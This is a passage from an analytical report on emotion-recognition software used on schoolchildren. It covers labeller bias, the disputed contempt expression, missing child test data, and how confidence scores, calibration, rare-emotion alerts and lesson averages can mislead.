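*Masking our emotions*, which tested how medical masks affect the recognition of expressions, found the opposite bias using adult actors. Its participants wrongly saw anger more often in white actors than in Black ones, with or without a mask. The study did not recruit trainee teachers, and it showed only textbook expressions, whereas Halberstadt's included subtler ones. Perhaps the bias towards seeing anger in Black faces mainly affects judgements of children, or of faces that are hard to read. Rhue's result for Microsoft would fit the second possibility, which would be a problem for schools because pupils seldom make textbook expressions during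 a lesson.

### How viewers' bias gets into the software

The clearest evidence that software learns its labellers' biases concerns gender. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) set out to separate biased labels from an unbalanced choice of pictures. If a collection labels more women than men as happy, the women in it may really be smiling more. So they compared only faces with the same facial movements. For happiness, unbiased labels should satisfy

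$$P(\text{happy label}\mid \text{AU6},\text{AU12},\text{woman}) = P(\text{happy label}\mid \text{AU6},\text{AU12},\text{man})$$

Chen and Joo used an earlier version of OpenFace to detect the two movements, after checking that it worked equally well on men and women. When both movements were present in AffectNet's hand-labelled pictures, the labellers called 86.0% of the women happy but only 77.8% of the men. They were also more likely to call men angry. The two laboratory collections that Chen and Joo examined showed no such bias.

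Chen and Joo then trained a network on another web collection and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of both the men and the women were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. After the researchers changed enough training labels to remove the bias, the figures were 36.6% and 36.0%. The training labels had therefore caused most of the difference.

Chen and Joo found no systematic racial bias in the labels, but this is weak evidence that the labels are unbiased. They warn that the collections contain mostly white faces, and their racial comparison was about "happy" labels, whereas the trainee teachers in Halberstadt's study had trouble with anger.

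Suppose that the people labelling a collection of children's faces share the trainee teachers' bias, and that the collection has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black children making the same expressions, none of them angry. If the labellers call 10% of the white children angry, a bias of 36% means that they call 13.6% of the Black children angry. A network that learned to copy them perfectly would produce these results:

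| | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers say "angry" | 100 | 136 |
| Software says "angry" | 100 | 136 |
| Accuracy against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Share wrongly called angry, judging by facial movements | 10% | 13.6% |

A network can learn racial bias from its training labels even if the data don't identify which children are Black. It receives the whole face, so training will adjust the weights to use skin colour or nose shape if either helps predict the labels. A provider that checks accuracy against labels with the same bias will find no difference between the groups, even if it checks carefully.

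Researchers can avoid this by using labels that don't depend on viewers, such as FACS codes or the movements the children were told to make. CAFE's labels are the expressions the photographers asked for, so the audit largely avoids the problem. But many tests, including Howard and colleagues' test of Microsoft's service and the comparison of FaceReader and DeepFace, first discard pictures on which human raters disagree. If raters misread some Black children's faces as angry, this filter removes the pictures that would show whether the software makes the same mistake.

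### The children missing from the tests

The main tests on children's photographs, by Howard, Bryant, Hallmen and their colleagues, use collections from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, so they provide no accuracy figure for children living in Africa, the Middle East or Asia. Fujiwara's team used FaceReader on Japanese children, but compared its scores with how the children said they felt, not with labels for their expressions.

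Evidence is also missing for some groups within the tested countries. CAFE includes East Asian and Latino children, but the audit gives no separate scores for them. Neither CAFE nor FairFace has a category for Indigenous Americans, Aboriginal Australians or Pacific Islanders, so tests on those collections can't show how well software works for these groups.

Li and colleagues advise users to try the software on a small sample of their own pictures first. A school could discover in this way that a product hardly ever recognises a sad face. It could not establish that the product treats two ethnic groups equally. If accuracy is about 60%, the number of children needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, with one picture per child and the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

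$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 380$$

Few schools have that many pupils in each of two ethnic groups, let alone labelled pictures of them, so the provider would have to run the test using pictures from many schools.

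## Whether contempt belongs on the list

Microsoft's service tended to score Black basketball players as more contemptuous than white players when their expressions were ambiguous. Calling either score wrong requires knowing what a contemptuous face looks like, and psychologists disagree about whether contempt has its own facial expression. Ekman added contempt to his list only in 1986, after he and Friesen got an unexpected result in a study.

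### One raised lip corner

Earlier writers had treated contempt as a minor variety of disgust. Ekman and Friesen thought it might be a separate but learned emotion, and predicted that its expression would vary between cultures. They tested three candidate expressions in their ten-country study by showing students two photographs of each, mixed in with the other faces.

| Candidate expression | Students who chose "contempt" |
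|---|---|
| One lip corner tightened and slightly raised | 75% |
| Both lip corners tightened and slightly raised | 36% |
| Whole upper lip slightly raised | 19% |

In FACS, the first expression combines AU12 and AU14 on one side of the face. Students agreed that it showed contempt about as often as they agreed on anger and disgust, and no two countries differed significantly. But when the people posing moved the same muscles on both sides, agreement halved, and in six of the ten countries the next most common answer was happiness. The proposed expression of contempt therefore differs from a tight-lipped smile mainly because it appears on only one side of the face.

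Ekman and Friesen noticed that contempt differed from the other emotions in several ways. Its expression was one-sided, while all the expressions they already considered universal were symmetrical. Nobody had published an observation of contempt in other primates, though a colleague told them he had seen the one-sided expression in macaques. Developmental psychologists disagreed about when each emotion first appears, but mostly agreed that contempt is among the last. Ekman and Friesen gave no age, but some five-year-olds may not feel contempt yet, which is a concern for anyone scoring them for it.

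The 1986 result also rested on very few pictures. Matsumoto (1992) points out in *More Evidence for the Universality of a Contempt Expression* that both photographs of the one-sided expression showed the same man, so the students might have been responding to something about his face. Matsumoto showed 12 photographs of men and women, including Japanese and Indonesian faces, to students in Japan, Poland and Hungary and to Vietnamese refugees newly arrived in the United States. In every group, between 61% and 94% of people chose "contempt" for each photograph.

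This answers the concern about relying on one man's face. But Matsumoto's participants, like the students in 1986, had to pick one of seven emotion words and could not answer "neutral" or "none of these".

### Disgust, contempt or nothing at all

James Russell had criticised forced choice in general, and he thought the contempt result showed the problem particularly clearly. In *The Relationship Among Expressions, Labels, and Descriptions of Contempt*, Matsumoto and Ekman summarise all 26 studies in the literature, including his experiments.

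In one of Russell's 1991 experiments, 120 adults chose from the usual seven words. Those who saw the contempt expression by itself most often called it disgust, while those who saw it after six other emotional faces most often called it contempt. The photograph was the same, so the difference came from the faces shown before it. When Russell let 160 native English speakers use their own words, 2% said "contempt". The most common answer, disgust, came from only 10%.

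Ekman, Maureen O'Sullivan and Matsumoto replied the same year with data from 42 Americans who had judged 12 contempt photographs. Contempt was the most common answer for every photograph, whichever expression came just before it, and agreement averaged 62%. They also objected that Russell's procedure was unlike ordinary life and gave participants hints about how to answer.

The reply addresses the effect of the preceding face, but not Russell's larger point. Its participants had seen a full range of emotions and were given the usual list of words, and Russell's participants also said "contempt" under those conditions.

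In 2000, H. L. Wagner tested how much the list of possible answers alone affects whether people label a face "contempt". He showed British participants pictures of six emotions, with neutral faces in place of the usual contempt faces. One group chose from the usual seven words, and 70.4% of their answers to the neutral faces were "contempt". The other group could also answer "none of these", and 90.5% of them did so for the neutral faces. The first group had apparently chosen "contempt" by elimination, after matching the other six words to faces that fitted them better.

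Wagner's figure for blank faces is higher than the 62.5% agreement that Americans had reached on real contempt expressions in a similar task. The two groups came from different countries, so the comparison is rough. Still, 60% or 70% agreement in a seven-word test is poor evidence for a contempt expression if blank faces can produce the same rate.

Matsumoto and Ekman reply that elimination should raise agreement, yet English speakers agree less about contempt than about other emotions. This is true, but elimination could still raise agreement from very low to moderate. Russell's 2% suggests that agreement without a list is very low, at least in English.

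### Whether the trouble is with the word

Matsumoto and Ekman's explanation is that English speakers connect the contempt expression with the right situations but have trouble with the word "contempt." To test this, they ran three experiments in which students in San Francisco judged faces and could always choose a neutral option.

In the first study, 120 students chose a word for each of 64 faces. In the second, 95 students matched faces to short stories. In the contempt story, someone hears an acquaintance bragging about an accomplishment that was not the acquaintance's own. The third split 186 students into three groups. One group used the same stories, one used more abstract versions (for contempt, "The person feels superior over another person, who has acted in a negative ..."), and one used a list of words.

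| Task | Contempt faces matched to contempt | Contempt faces matched to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Words, first experiment | 45.9% | 21.1% |
| Stories, second experiment | 64.4% | 11.6% |
| Stories, third experiment | 53.6% | 15.1% |
| Abstract story, third experiment | 52.9% | 13.7% |
| Words, third experiment | 38.3% | 32.4% |

The students did better with stories than with words. They also rarely called neutral faces contemptuous (about 2% of the time in the first experiment), so the process of elimination Wagner described can't explain these results.

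The students then had to name the feeling in each story. For anger, fear, happiness and sadness, at least 86% gave a suitable word. In the second experiment, the most common answer for the bragging story was "annoyed", and only 13.1% of the answers were related to contempt. In a fourth study, students said they used, heard and read the word "contempt" less than the words for the other six emotions. Matsumoto and Ekman wonder whether its resemblance to "content" causes confusion.

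The best support for their explanation comes from other languages. In a 1999 study by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, 61% of participants in Orissa, India, called the expression contempt in their own words. Among Americans, 19% called it contempt and 29% called it annoyance. The Indian participants had no list to choose from, so their answers can't be explained by elimination or the choice of alternatives. Japanese participants in another study rated the same expression much higher for contempt than for disgust, while Americans did the reverse.

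But the difficulty doesn't seem confined to English. In an Italian study that combined American and Italian posers, only 38% of the answers were "contempt", even though participants chose from a fixed list. Some of the Italian poses used both sides of the mouth, which probably lowered the figure.

The students' word for the bragging story also allows a different reading of the results, in which the one-sided expression shows mild disapproval and the students matched it to the story where a person would mildly disapprove. The story task can't distinguish mild disapproval from contempt, because it measures which situation fits a face best, not how well it fits.

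A bigger gap is that none of the 26 studies recorded people who were feeling contempt and counted how often the lip corner rose. Nearly all of them asked viewers to judge photographs. One asked 20 Americans to produce expressions to suit stories about moral violations, and they tended to tighten their lips for violations of duty and respect towards a community, though on both sides of the face as well as on one. These studies therefore provide no estimate of how strongly the feeling of contempt is linked to the expression, whereas for the original six emotions researchers at least have figures to debate.

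If Matsumoto and Ekman are right, the expression is universal and the problem lies with the English word. Ekman's theory would survive, but software's "contempt" labels would still be unreliable, because the software is trained by labellers who don't reliably attach that word to the expression.

### Few pictures and different rules

Three of the best-known research collections include contempt: FER+, which Microsoft researchers built with crowd workers; AffectNet, which many of the open models are trained on; and CK+, a standard laboratory collection of posed expressions.

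| Collection | Contempt images | How the labels arose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FER+ | "Very few" in training; apparently 24 in the test set | Votes of ten crowd workers per image | No figure for contempt |
| AffectNet | 5,135, or 1.6% of the images with one of the eight labels | Usually one trained annotator per image | 66.9% between two annotators |
| CK+ | 18 of 327 labelled sequences | A rule about facial movements, then inspection by researchers | No viewer test of the contempt label |

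Contempt is the rarest of the eight categories in AffectNet, although Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) searched the web in six languages for faces showing each emotion. Annotators labelled 2.4% of the pictures returned for contempt as contemptuous, 20.1% as neutral and 30.1% as happy. People may seldom post contemptuous pictures of themselves, or the expression may be hard to see in a still photograph.

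The 66.9% agreement rate for contempt compares well with the results for untrained viewers and is slightly higher than AffectNet's rate for anger. But these annotators had a tutorial with definitions and examples, followed by three training sessions with feedback. They had learned a common rule for which faces to call contemptuous, and their agreement is not evidence that the rule is right. When the second annotator disagreed, the most common alternatives were neutral (10.2%) and happy (7.5%).

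*The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) defines contempt by facial movement. The researchers filmed adults performing facial movements on instruction, and FACS coders recorded the movements. The researchers then compared the codes with a table in the FACS manual that lists the movements for each emotion. The table had no entry for contempt, so they made their own rule, which required AU14 on one or both sides of the face.

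This rule doesn't match the 1986 finding, in which only 36% of students identified the symmetrical version of the expression as contempt. It also leaves out AU12, half of the expression that Ekman and Friesen proposed. A network trained on CK+ and one trained on photographs of the 1986 expression could therefore classify the same face differently, and each would be correct by the labels it was trained on.

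The software that Lucey and colleagues tested recognised contempt in 25% of cases from the shape of the face, in 22% from its texture, and in 84% from the two together. These percentages are based on 32 faces, but the published inventory has only 18, so the test seems to have used a different selection. The program first subtracted each person's neutral face, which probably helped a good deal because contempt is such a small movement.

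### Too few contempt labels or too many

The network that Barsoum and colleagues trained on FER+ missed nearly all the contemptuous test faces, and it never labeled any other face as contemptuous. FER+ has so few examples of contempt that a network can ignore the category with almost no increase in its training error.

Microsoft's commercial service had similar results. When Mollahosseini and colleagues ran it on AffectNet's test pictures, it was 94% accurate for neutral faces, 85% for happy ones and 4% for contemptuous ones.

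Engineers can force a network to take a rare category seriously by penalising mistakes on it more heavily. Mollahosseini and colleagues did this with a network of their own. It then recognised 53.8% of contemptuous faces, but it also labelled 12.2% of happy faces and 10.9% of neutral faces as contemptuous. Happy faces were about eleven times as common as contemptuous ones in the test set, so these errors swamped the correct answers. The positive predictive value follows from the F1 score, which was 0.27 for contempt, and the sensitivity $S$:

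$$P = \frac{F_1\,S}{2S - F_1} = \frac{0.27 \times 0.538}{2 \times 0.538 - 0.27} \approx 0.18$$

Fewer than one in five of the network's contempt labels were right. When the researchers changed only the mix of test faces, so that every expression was equally common, the same network's F1 rose to 0.59, which corresponds to a positive predictive value of about 65%.

Better networks and more data have presumably improved on these 2017 figures, but developers must still choose between a network that hardly ever reports contempt and one that reports it more often, but mostly in people who are smiling or have a neutral expression. The same choice arises for any category that is rare and easy to confuse with common ones.

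Many researchers leave contempt out. *Local Learning with Deep and Handcrafted Features* (2018) notes that tests on AffectNet use either eight categories or the seven that remain without contempt. Software without the category can't report contempt and may give contemptuous faces some other label.

Kutt, Sobczyk and Nalepa, in *Evaluation of Selected APIs for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions*, compared Microsoft's Face API with one from Kairos. Their contempt pictures came from three posed collections: 18 from CK+, 22 from an Amsterdam set, and 67 from Radboud, with a second view of each Radboud face from an angle. Kairos had no contempt category, so it scored zero on all of them. Kutt and colleagues count Microsoft's longer list of emotions as an advantage, but this is true only if the extra labels are usually right, and their written results give no accuracy figure for contempt.

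The same comparison included faces posed to show pride and shame, which neither service had on its list. The services often labelled pride as joy and shame as neutral. Software can therefore misreport an emotion missing from its list as a more common one. Without a contempt category, it could mislabel a smirking pupil as "happy" or "neutral", which is much less damaging than a false "contempt".

### Eight photographs of children

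There is very little evidence on how well a commercial service recognises contempt in children. Of the four child collections on which Howard and colleagues tested Microsoft's service, only Radboud includes contempt. It has 240 pictures of ten children, with 30 pictures for each of eight expressions. Only eight of the contempt pictures passed the filter for 75% agreement among human raters. The next lowest number was 20, for sadness, while all 30 happy pictures passed.

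Too few adults saw contempt in 22 of the children's 30 attempts to show it, even though the children had practised. Most attempts therefore had no agreed contempt label for the software to match.

Microsoft's service labelled four of the eight remaining pictures correctly. If the pictures were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 16% to 84%. That interval is too narrow, because the collection has three pictures of each child per expression, so the eight could show as few as three children. They were also the clearest of the 30. The result doesn't establish whether the software is quite good at recognising posed contempt in children or nearly useless at it.

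Measuring how accurately software detects contempt in unposed children would require viewers who agree on which children look contemptuous. If adults disagree about most of the trained children in a studio, they are unlikely to agree more about ordinary pupils who are chewing, talking or looking out of the window.

### What children make of the expression

*Validating the Radboud faces database from a child's perspective* (Verpaalen, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2019) asked 652 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 to label the adult faces in the same collection. The children did this in their classrooms, choosing from eight expressions, including neutral, or "other". The researchers first explained every emotion in plain language, and again to any child who was unsure.

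The children gave the intended answer for 97.9% of happy faces and 67.7% of angry ones, but for only 46.9% of contemptuous ones, the lowest rate for any expression. They called 21.6% of the contemptuous faces neutral and 15.9% "other". They also rated contempt as the least clear expression and the least negative of the negative expressions. Many told the researchers they did not know what the word meant.

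They also labeled other expressions as contempt, including 12.4% of disgusted faces and 10.4% of angry ones. Each expression was about equally common, so roughly 53% of their contempt labels would have been correct.

To allow for children who overuse a word, Verpaalen and colleagues also used Wagner's stricter score, which multiplies sensitivity by positive predictive value. The table shows the results for contempt.

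| Age | Girls, contempt | Boys, contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% | 25% |
| 9 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 41% |
| 11 | 37% | 36% |
| 12 | 39% | 32% |

For happy faces, the same score was at least 92% in every group. Recognition of contempt improved between the ages of eight and ten and then levelled off, so there is little sign that the oldest children would soon find it easy.

Adults who had judged the same collection recognised contempt only about half the time, so the children's age alone is unlikely to explain their difficulty with it. Children did much worse than adults on fear and anger, but almost as well on contempt. Verpaalen and colleagues suggest that a raised lip corner is too subtle a display, or that the word is hard to use. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they show that the problem also occurs among people who were not answering in English.

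These children were judging adults, so the study gives no direct evidence about when children feel contempt or make the face themselves. But its findings mean that a researcher could not validate a contempt score by asking eight-year-olds whether they had felt contempt. Many would not understand the question, and those who had just heard the definition might say yes to be helpful.

### What a contempt score may reflect in a pupil

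The contempt expression is a slight movement at one corner of the mouth, and pupils make similar movements for many reasons other than contempt. A girl may smirk because she has thought of a joke and is trying not to laugh. A boy may have a crooked smile, or the camera may catch an ordinary smile when one side has risen before the other. A pupil struggling with long division may press his lips together harder on one side. All of these involve AU12, AU14 or a neighbouring movement.

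A face can also look lopsided without moving. Some mouths are uneven at rest. A cheek propped on a hand pushes up the corner of the lips, and a head turned partly away from the camera can make one corner look higher. Software that compares a new picture with the pupil's resting face can allow for a permanently uneven mouth, but not for a propped cheek or a turned head.

The errors in the tests fit this account. When the AffectNet network wrongly labeled a face as contempt, the face was usually happy or neutral. The annotators disagreed mainly over the same two categories, and the children most often mistook contempt for neutral. Pupils also spend a large part of the school day with expressions between a smile and a blank face.

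Suppose a camera photographs 1,000 faces during lessons, and viewers would call 600 of them neutral, 390 happy and 10 contemptuous. Software with the error rates of the AffectNet network would correctly label about five of the contemptuous faces, but would also label about 65 neutral faces and 48 happy ones as contemptuous. A teacher would receive about 118 reports of contempt, of which about 113 would concern children who looked neutral or happy to an ordinary viewer.

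Low contempt scores occur simply because the softmax never gives a category exactly zero. Every face therefore gets some contempt score, even if nobody would see contempt in it. A spreadsheet of these scores can make every child in a class look slightly contemptuous.

### Telling a teacher that a child is contemptuous

Unlike most negative labels, which describe how a child is doing, contempt describes what the child thinks of someone else. Wagner defines it as an emotion about another person that involves a feeling of superiority and a negative view of that person. In a lesson, that person is most obviously the teacher.

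If the software wrongly labels a pupil as sad, the teacher may ask him whether anything is wrong, which takes a minute and causes some embarrassment. A mistaken label of contempt may lead the teacher to see insolence in a half smile and respond with a reprimand or just with less patience. The pupil can't easily defend himself, because he would have to prove that he hadn't been feeling superior, and an eight-year-old may not know what contempt means.

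The harm would probably fall unequally on pupils, given the racial differences in Microsoft's contempt scores and in trainee teachers' judgements of anger. A teacher already inclined to see a Black pupil as hostile could take the score as independent confirmation, even though it may reflect a bias that the software learned from people.

One reason to include contempt is that contempt between pupils can be a sign of bullying, which a school might reasonably want to know about early. But a contempt score for a cropped face does not identify whom the contempt is aimed at. A teacher who watched the group for a few minutes could see who was mocking whom.

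A school that still wanted to act on the scores would have to weigh missed cases against false accusations. If a fraction $p$ of the contempt labels are correct, acting on them does more good than harm only when

$$\frac{\text{benefit of acting on a correct label}}{\text{harm of acting on a false label}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the example with 1,000 faces, the right-hand side is about 21, so correctly detecting one contemptuous look would have to do more good than the harm done by wrongly treating 21 children as contemptuous. It is hard to think of a case where it would.

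Schools and researchers whose software reports contempt can discard that column. In a product such as FaceReader, whose scores need not add up to a fixed total, nothing else has to change. Where the scores sum to one, dividing each remaining score by one minus the contempt score restores the total:

$$q'_k = \frac{q_k}{1 - q_{\text{contempt}}}$$

Removing contempt from the list would not change the order of the other emotions. But if a face scored highest for contempt, the emotion with the second-highest score would become the top label, possibly on very weak evidence. It would be safer to record no emotion for that face.

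## What the confidence scores mean and what happens when they are averaged

The softmax raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each category's raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results. Removing contempt from a confidence vector lowers that sum, which raises every other score even though the face has not changed.

Suppose a service with four categories gives a child's face raw numbers of 3 for sadness, 1 for neutral, and 0 for both anger and happiness. Raising $e$ to each number gives 20.09, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to about 24.80. Sadness therefore scores 20.09 / 24.80, or 0.81. The last two columns show how the scores for the same face change if the provider adds a category for confusion or removes the neutral one.

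| Category | Raw number | Four categories | Confusion added | Neutral removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 3 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 | – |
| Anger | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Happiness | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Confusion | 3 | – | 0.45 | – |

(Each column adds up to one, apart from rounding. In practice, retraining the network with a new list would also change the raw numbers.) Two services could therefore find the same evidence of sadness in a face but return scores of 0.45 and 0.81.

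The softmax also discards the overall strength of the evidence. If all four raw numbers were ten lower, the scores would be the same, because every power of $e$ would shrink by the same factor. A face that fits sadness badly, but fits the other categories even worse, can therefore get the same 0.81 for sadness as a face that fits sadness well.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) explains that in classifiers like these generally, softmax confidence shows which category on the list fits best, not whether any of them fits. In one of its comparisons, stronger image features raised accuracy on the known categories from 10% to 50%, but also raised the rate at which the classifier confidently accepted images from outside those categories from 48% to 87%. *Open-Set Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) describes the same problem with faces, where confidence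 is close to 1 whether or not the expression is on the list. A school therefore can't rely on a low score to flag an expression that isn't on the list, such as a boy's face just before he sneezes.

### What 0.8 for sadness could mean

A teacher might take a sadness score of 0.8 to mean that a child is "80% sad", and some training material and documentation encourage this reading. *The Face API*, a lesson in an exam course on Microsoft's services, says that the closer a score is to one, the stronger the emotion. VisionLabs' *Face Engine SDK 5.3.0* describes its sadness score as running from 0 ("not sad") to 1 ("sad"). Hume AI explained its scores both as the intensity of facial movements and as the likelihood that a viewer would use the label. Intensity and likelihood tend to rise together, because strong expressions are often easier to label, but they are not the same.

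Researchers can compare confidence scores with the intensity of an expression if they control the intensity themselves. In *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions*, Calvo, Fernández-Martín and colleagues (2018) turned photographs of 40 people into short videos in which a neutral face gradually became a full expression. They ran FACET, a commercial program from iMotions, on each of the videos' 31 steps. FACET registered happiness at 13.3% of full intensity, but sadness only at 36.7%.

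FACET returns an evidence score $E$ for each emotion, which converts to a probability as follows:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-E}}$$

Evidence scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.999. Once the program assigns a high probability to a smile, a much broader smile can hardly raise it.

A score of 0.8 could instead be the probability of a label. That could mean that 80% of viewers would call the face sad, or that there is an 80% chance that "sad" would be the most common answer. If six of ten viewers call a face sad, the correct score is 0.6 under the first definition and 1 under the second. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues for matching scores to the whole distribution of answers when people disagree, because the majority label hides the disagreement.

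Neither definition gives the probability that the child is sad. Suppose, for illustration, that viewers would call 80% of the faces with this score sad. Suppose also that half of the children who look sad to viewers really are sad, as are 10% of those who don't. Then

$$P(\text{child is sad}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

The software supplies only the 0.8. The other two numbers have to come from research on what children feel when they look sad, and nobody seems to have measured them in ordinary lessons.

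### Calibration

A score that predicts labels is calibrated if it matches how often the label is right. If software labels 100 faces with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of the labels should be correct. The usual summary of how far software departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by their top score, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. A bin with $n_m$ of the $n$ faces counts in proportion to its size:

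$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here is an invented test with 100 faces:

| Top score | Faces | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.13. The software in this example is overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is widest for the highest scores, which a school is most likely to act on.

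*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that a low ECE does not mean that software is accurate. In the charades videos of autistic children, 53.5% of the frames were neutral. A program that answered "neutral" with a confidence of 0.535 every time would have had an ECE of zero on those frames, even though it could not tell one expression from another. ECE also uses only the highest score for each frame, so it can't show whether a second-place score of 0.2 for fear means anything.

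Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network labels almost all of its training pictures correctly, it can still reduce its training error by becoming more confident. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by the same constant $T$. With $T = 2$, the sadness score of 0.81 in the first example falls to 0.55, and sadness remains the top label. Customers who receive only the scores $q_k$ can do this themselves, because

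$$q'_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

gives the same result. But they need labelled pictures to choose $T$, preferably from their own cameras. Earlier research cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that both accuracy and calibration get worse when new pictures differ from the training pictures.

Wang's November 2026 study of posed adult faces shows how much calibration can vary with the people in the pictures. It tested five models on faces of adults aged 19 to 31 and adults aged 69 to 80. Three of the models were trained on RAF-DB, a collection of web pictures, and two on AffectNet.

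| Model and training collection | ECE, younger adults | ECE, older adults |
|---|---|---|
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| POSTER++ and QCS, AffectNet | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

POSTER++ and QCS appear with both collections, so network design can't explain why their calibration worsened with age for one collection and stayed steady for the other. The AffectNet models were well calibrated overall even though they mislabelled most of the older neutral faces, which is another reason not to rely on ECE alone.

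No one seems to have published comparable figures for children. Hallmen and colleagues call the five models in their child audit miscalibrated, but they mean that the last layer draws the boundaries between labels in the wrong places. They did not compare confidence with accuracy.

The models may be poorly calibrated on children's faces, because viewers often disagree about them. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested four public models on film clips, each labelled by ten people. The models' ECE ranged from 0.094 to 0.158. They were well calibrated on clips where the labellers agreed, but became more overconfident as disagreement grew. A model trained on all ten votes had an ECE of only 0.036 and an accuracy of about 72%, similar to the others. The clips weren't specifically of children, but adults also often misread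 the expressions in CAFE's pictures of children.

A low score, even a calibrated one, can occur because viewers might disagree about the face or because the picture might be unlike anything in the training data. The score alone doesn't show which. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift in Facial Expression Recognition*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) separated these cases by training five networks. If every network splits its score evenly between sadness and neutral, the face is probably ambiguous. If some networks give nearly all of their score to sadness and others give nearly all of theirs to neutral, the average looks much the same, but the picture is probably unlike the training data.

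The method was better at identifying ambiguous faces than badly corrupted pictures. The average uncertainty of the individual networks had a correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, while disagreement between the networks detected badly corrupted pictures with an average AUC of only 0.70. A school would want to treat an ambiguous face as ambiguous and throw out an unusable picture, but a single confidence vector doesn't show whether the face is ambiguous or the picture is unusable.

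### Alerts for a rare emotion

Some schools might ignore the scores and look only at alerts, such as a message sent whenever the software labels a face angry. As with fear and contempt, most of these alerts will be false if anger is rare enough.

Suppose viewers would see anger in 2% of the frames from a lesson, and the software flags 50% of those frames (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (a specificity of 95%). In 10,000 frames, it would flag 100 correctly and 490 wrongly, so only about 17% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%. The absence of a flag isn't very informative either, since viewers would see anger in 1.1% of the unflagged frames, compared with 2% of all frames.

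Rarity also distorts scores that were calibrated in a laboratory test. Suppose the test had eight equally common expressions, so the odds of anger were 1 to 7, and that a score of 0.8 was right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the lesson, the odds of anger before anyone looks at a face are only 2 to 98. If angry faces and other faces look the same in both places, the odds for a face with that score become

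$$4 \times \frac{2/98}{1/7} = \frac{4}{7}$$

This is a probability of 36%. The provider's claim about calibration could be entirely true of its test and badly wrong in the classroom.

### Averaging over a lesson

Averaging many frames seems like an obvious way to deal with unreliable scores, and Microsoft once offered this in a video service. The service, described in *Announcing face and emotion detection for Azure Media Analytics*, averaged the eight scores over all the faces in the picture, by default in two-second windows. Microsoft suggested using it to gauge an audience's reaction.

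A class average can hide the children a teacher needs to find. A mean sadness score of 0.2 in a class of 25 could come from every pupil scoring 0.2, or from five pupils scoring 1 and twenty scoring 0.

Scores that sum to one can also produce misleading trends. Tonguç and Ozaydın Ozkara (2020), in *Automatic recognition of student emotions from facial expressions during a lecture*, used Microsoft's software to track 67 university students and reported that happiness rose rapidly in the last part of the lecture while all the other emotions fell. But when the happiness score rises, the other scores must fall by the same total amount. The students may have smiled more as the lecture ended, with no separate decline in anger, fear or sadness.

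The result can also depend on how researchers calculate the average. FACET scores every frame separately. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) chose one emotion per video by converting the evidence scores to odds and adding them up. They did this because evidence scores are logarithms, so a plain average of them does not reflect the odds.

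For example, anger might have an evidence score of 1 in each of ten frames, while surprise has a score of 3 in one frame and 0 in the other nine.

| Rule | Anger | Surprise | Chosen emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average evidence score | 1.0 | 0.3 | Anger |
| Average probability | 0.91 | 0.55 | Anger |
| Total odds | 100 | 1,009 | Surprise |

Adding odds makes sense for clips of about five seconds that show one expression, like those in the first part of their study. If the odds are added over a whole lesson, a single yawn could determine the result.

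### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it keeps

Suppose a camera takes one frame of a pupil per second for 40 minutes, or 2,400 frames. Each score contains a random error $e_t$, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and a systematic error $b$. The error in the average is

$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t$$

If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 2,400 of them has a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{2400}$, or about 0.006, but averaging doesn't reduce the systematic error.

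Talking causes this second type of error. Speech moves the jaw and lower face, producing movements that include AU26 and AU27, according to *Listen to Your Face* (2017). Expression software often labels faces with open mouths as surprised.

Suppose a pupil is never surprised, and the software gives a surprise score of 0.05 when the pupil is silent and 0.5 when the pupil is talking. If the pupil talks for a share $s$ of the lesson, the average score will approach

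$$0.05\,(1-s) + 0.5\,s = 0.05 + 0.45\,s$$

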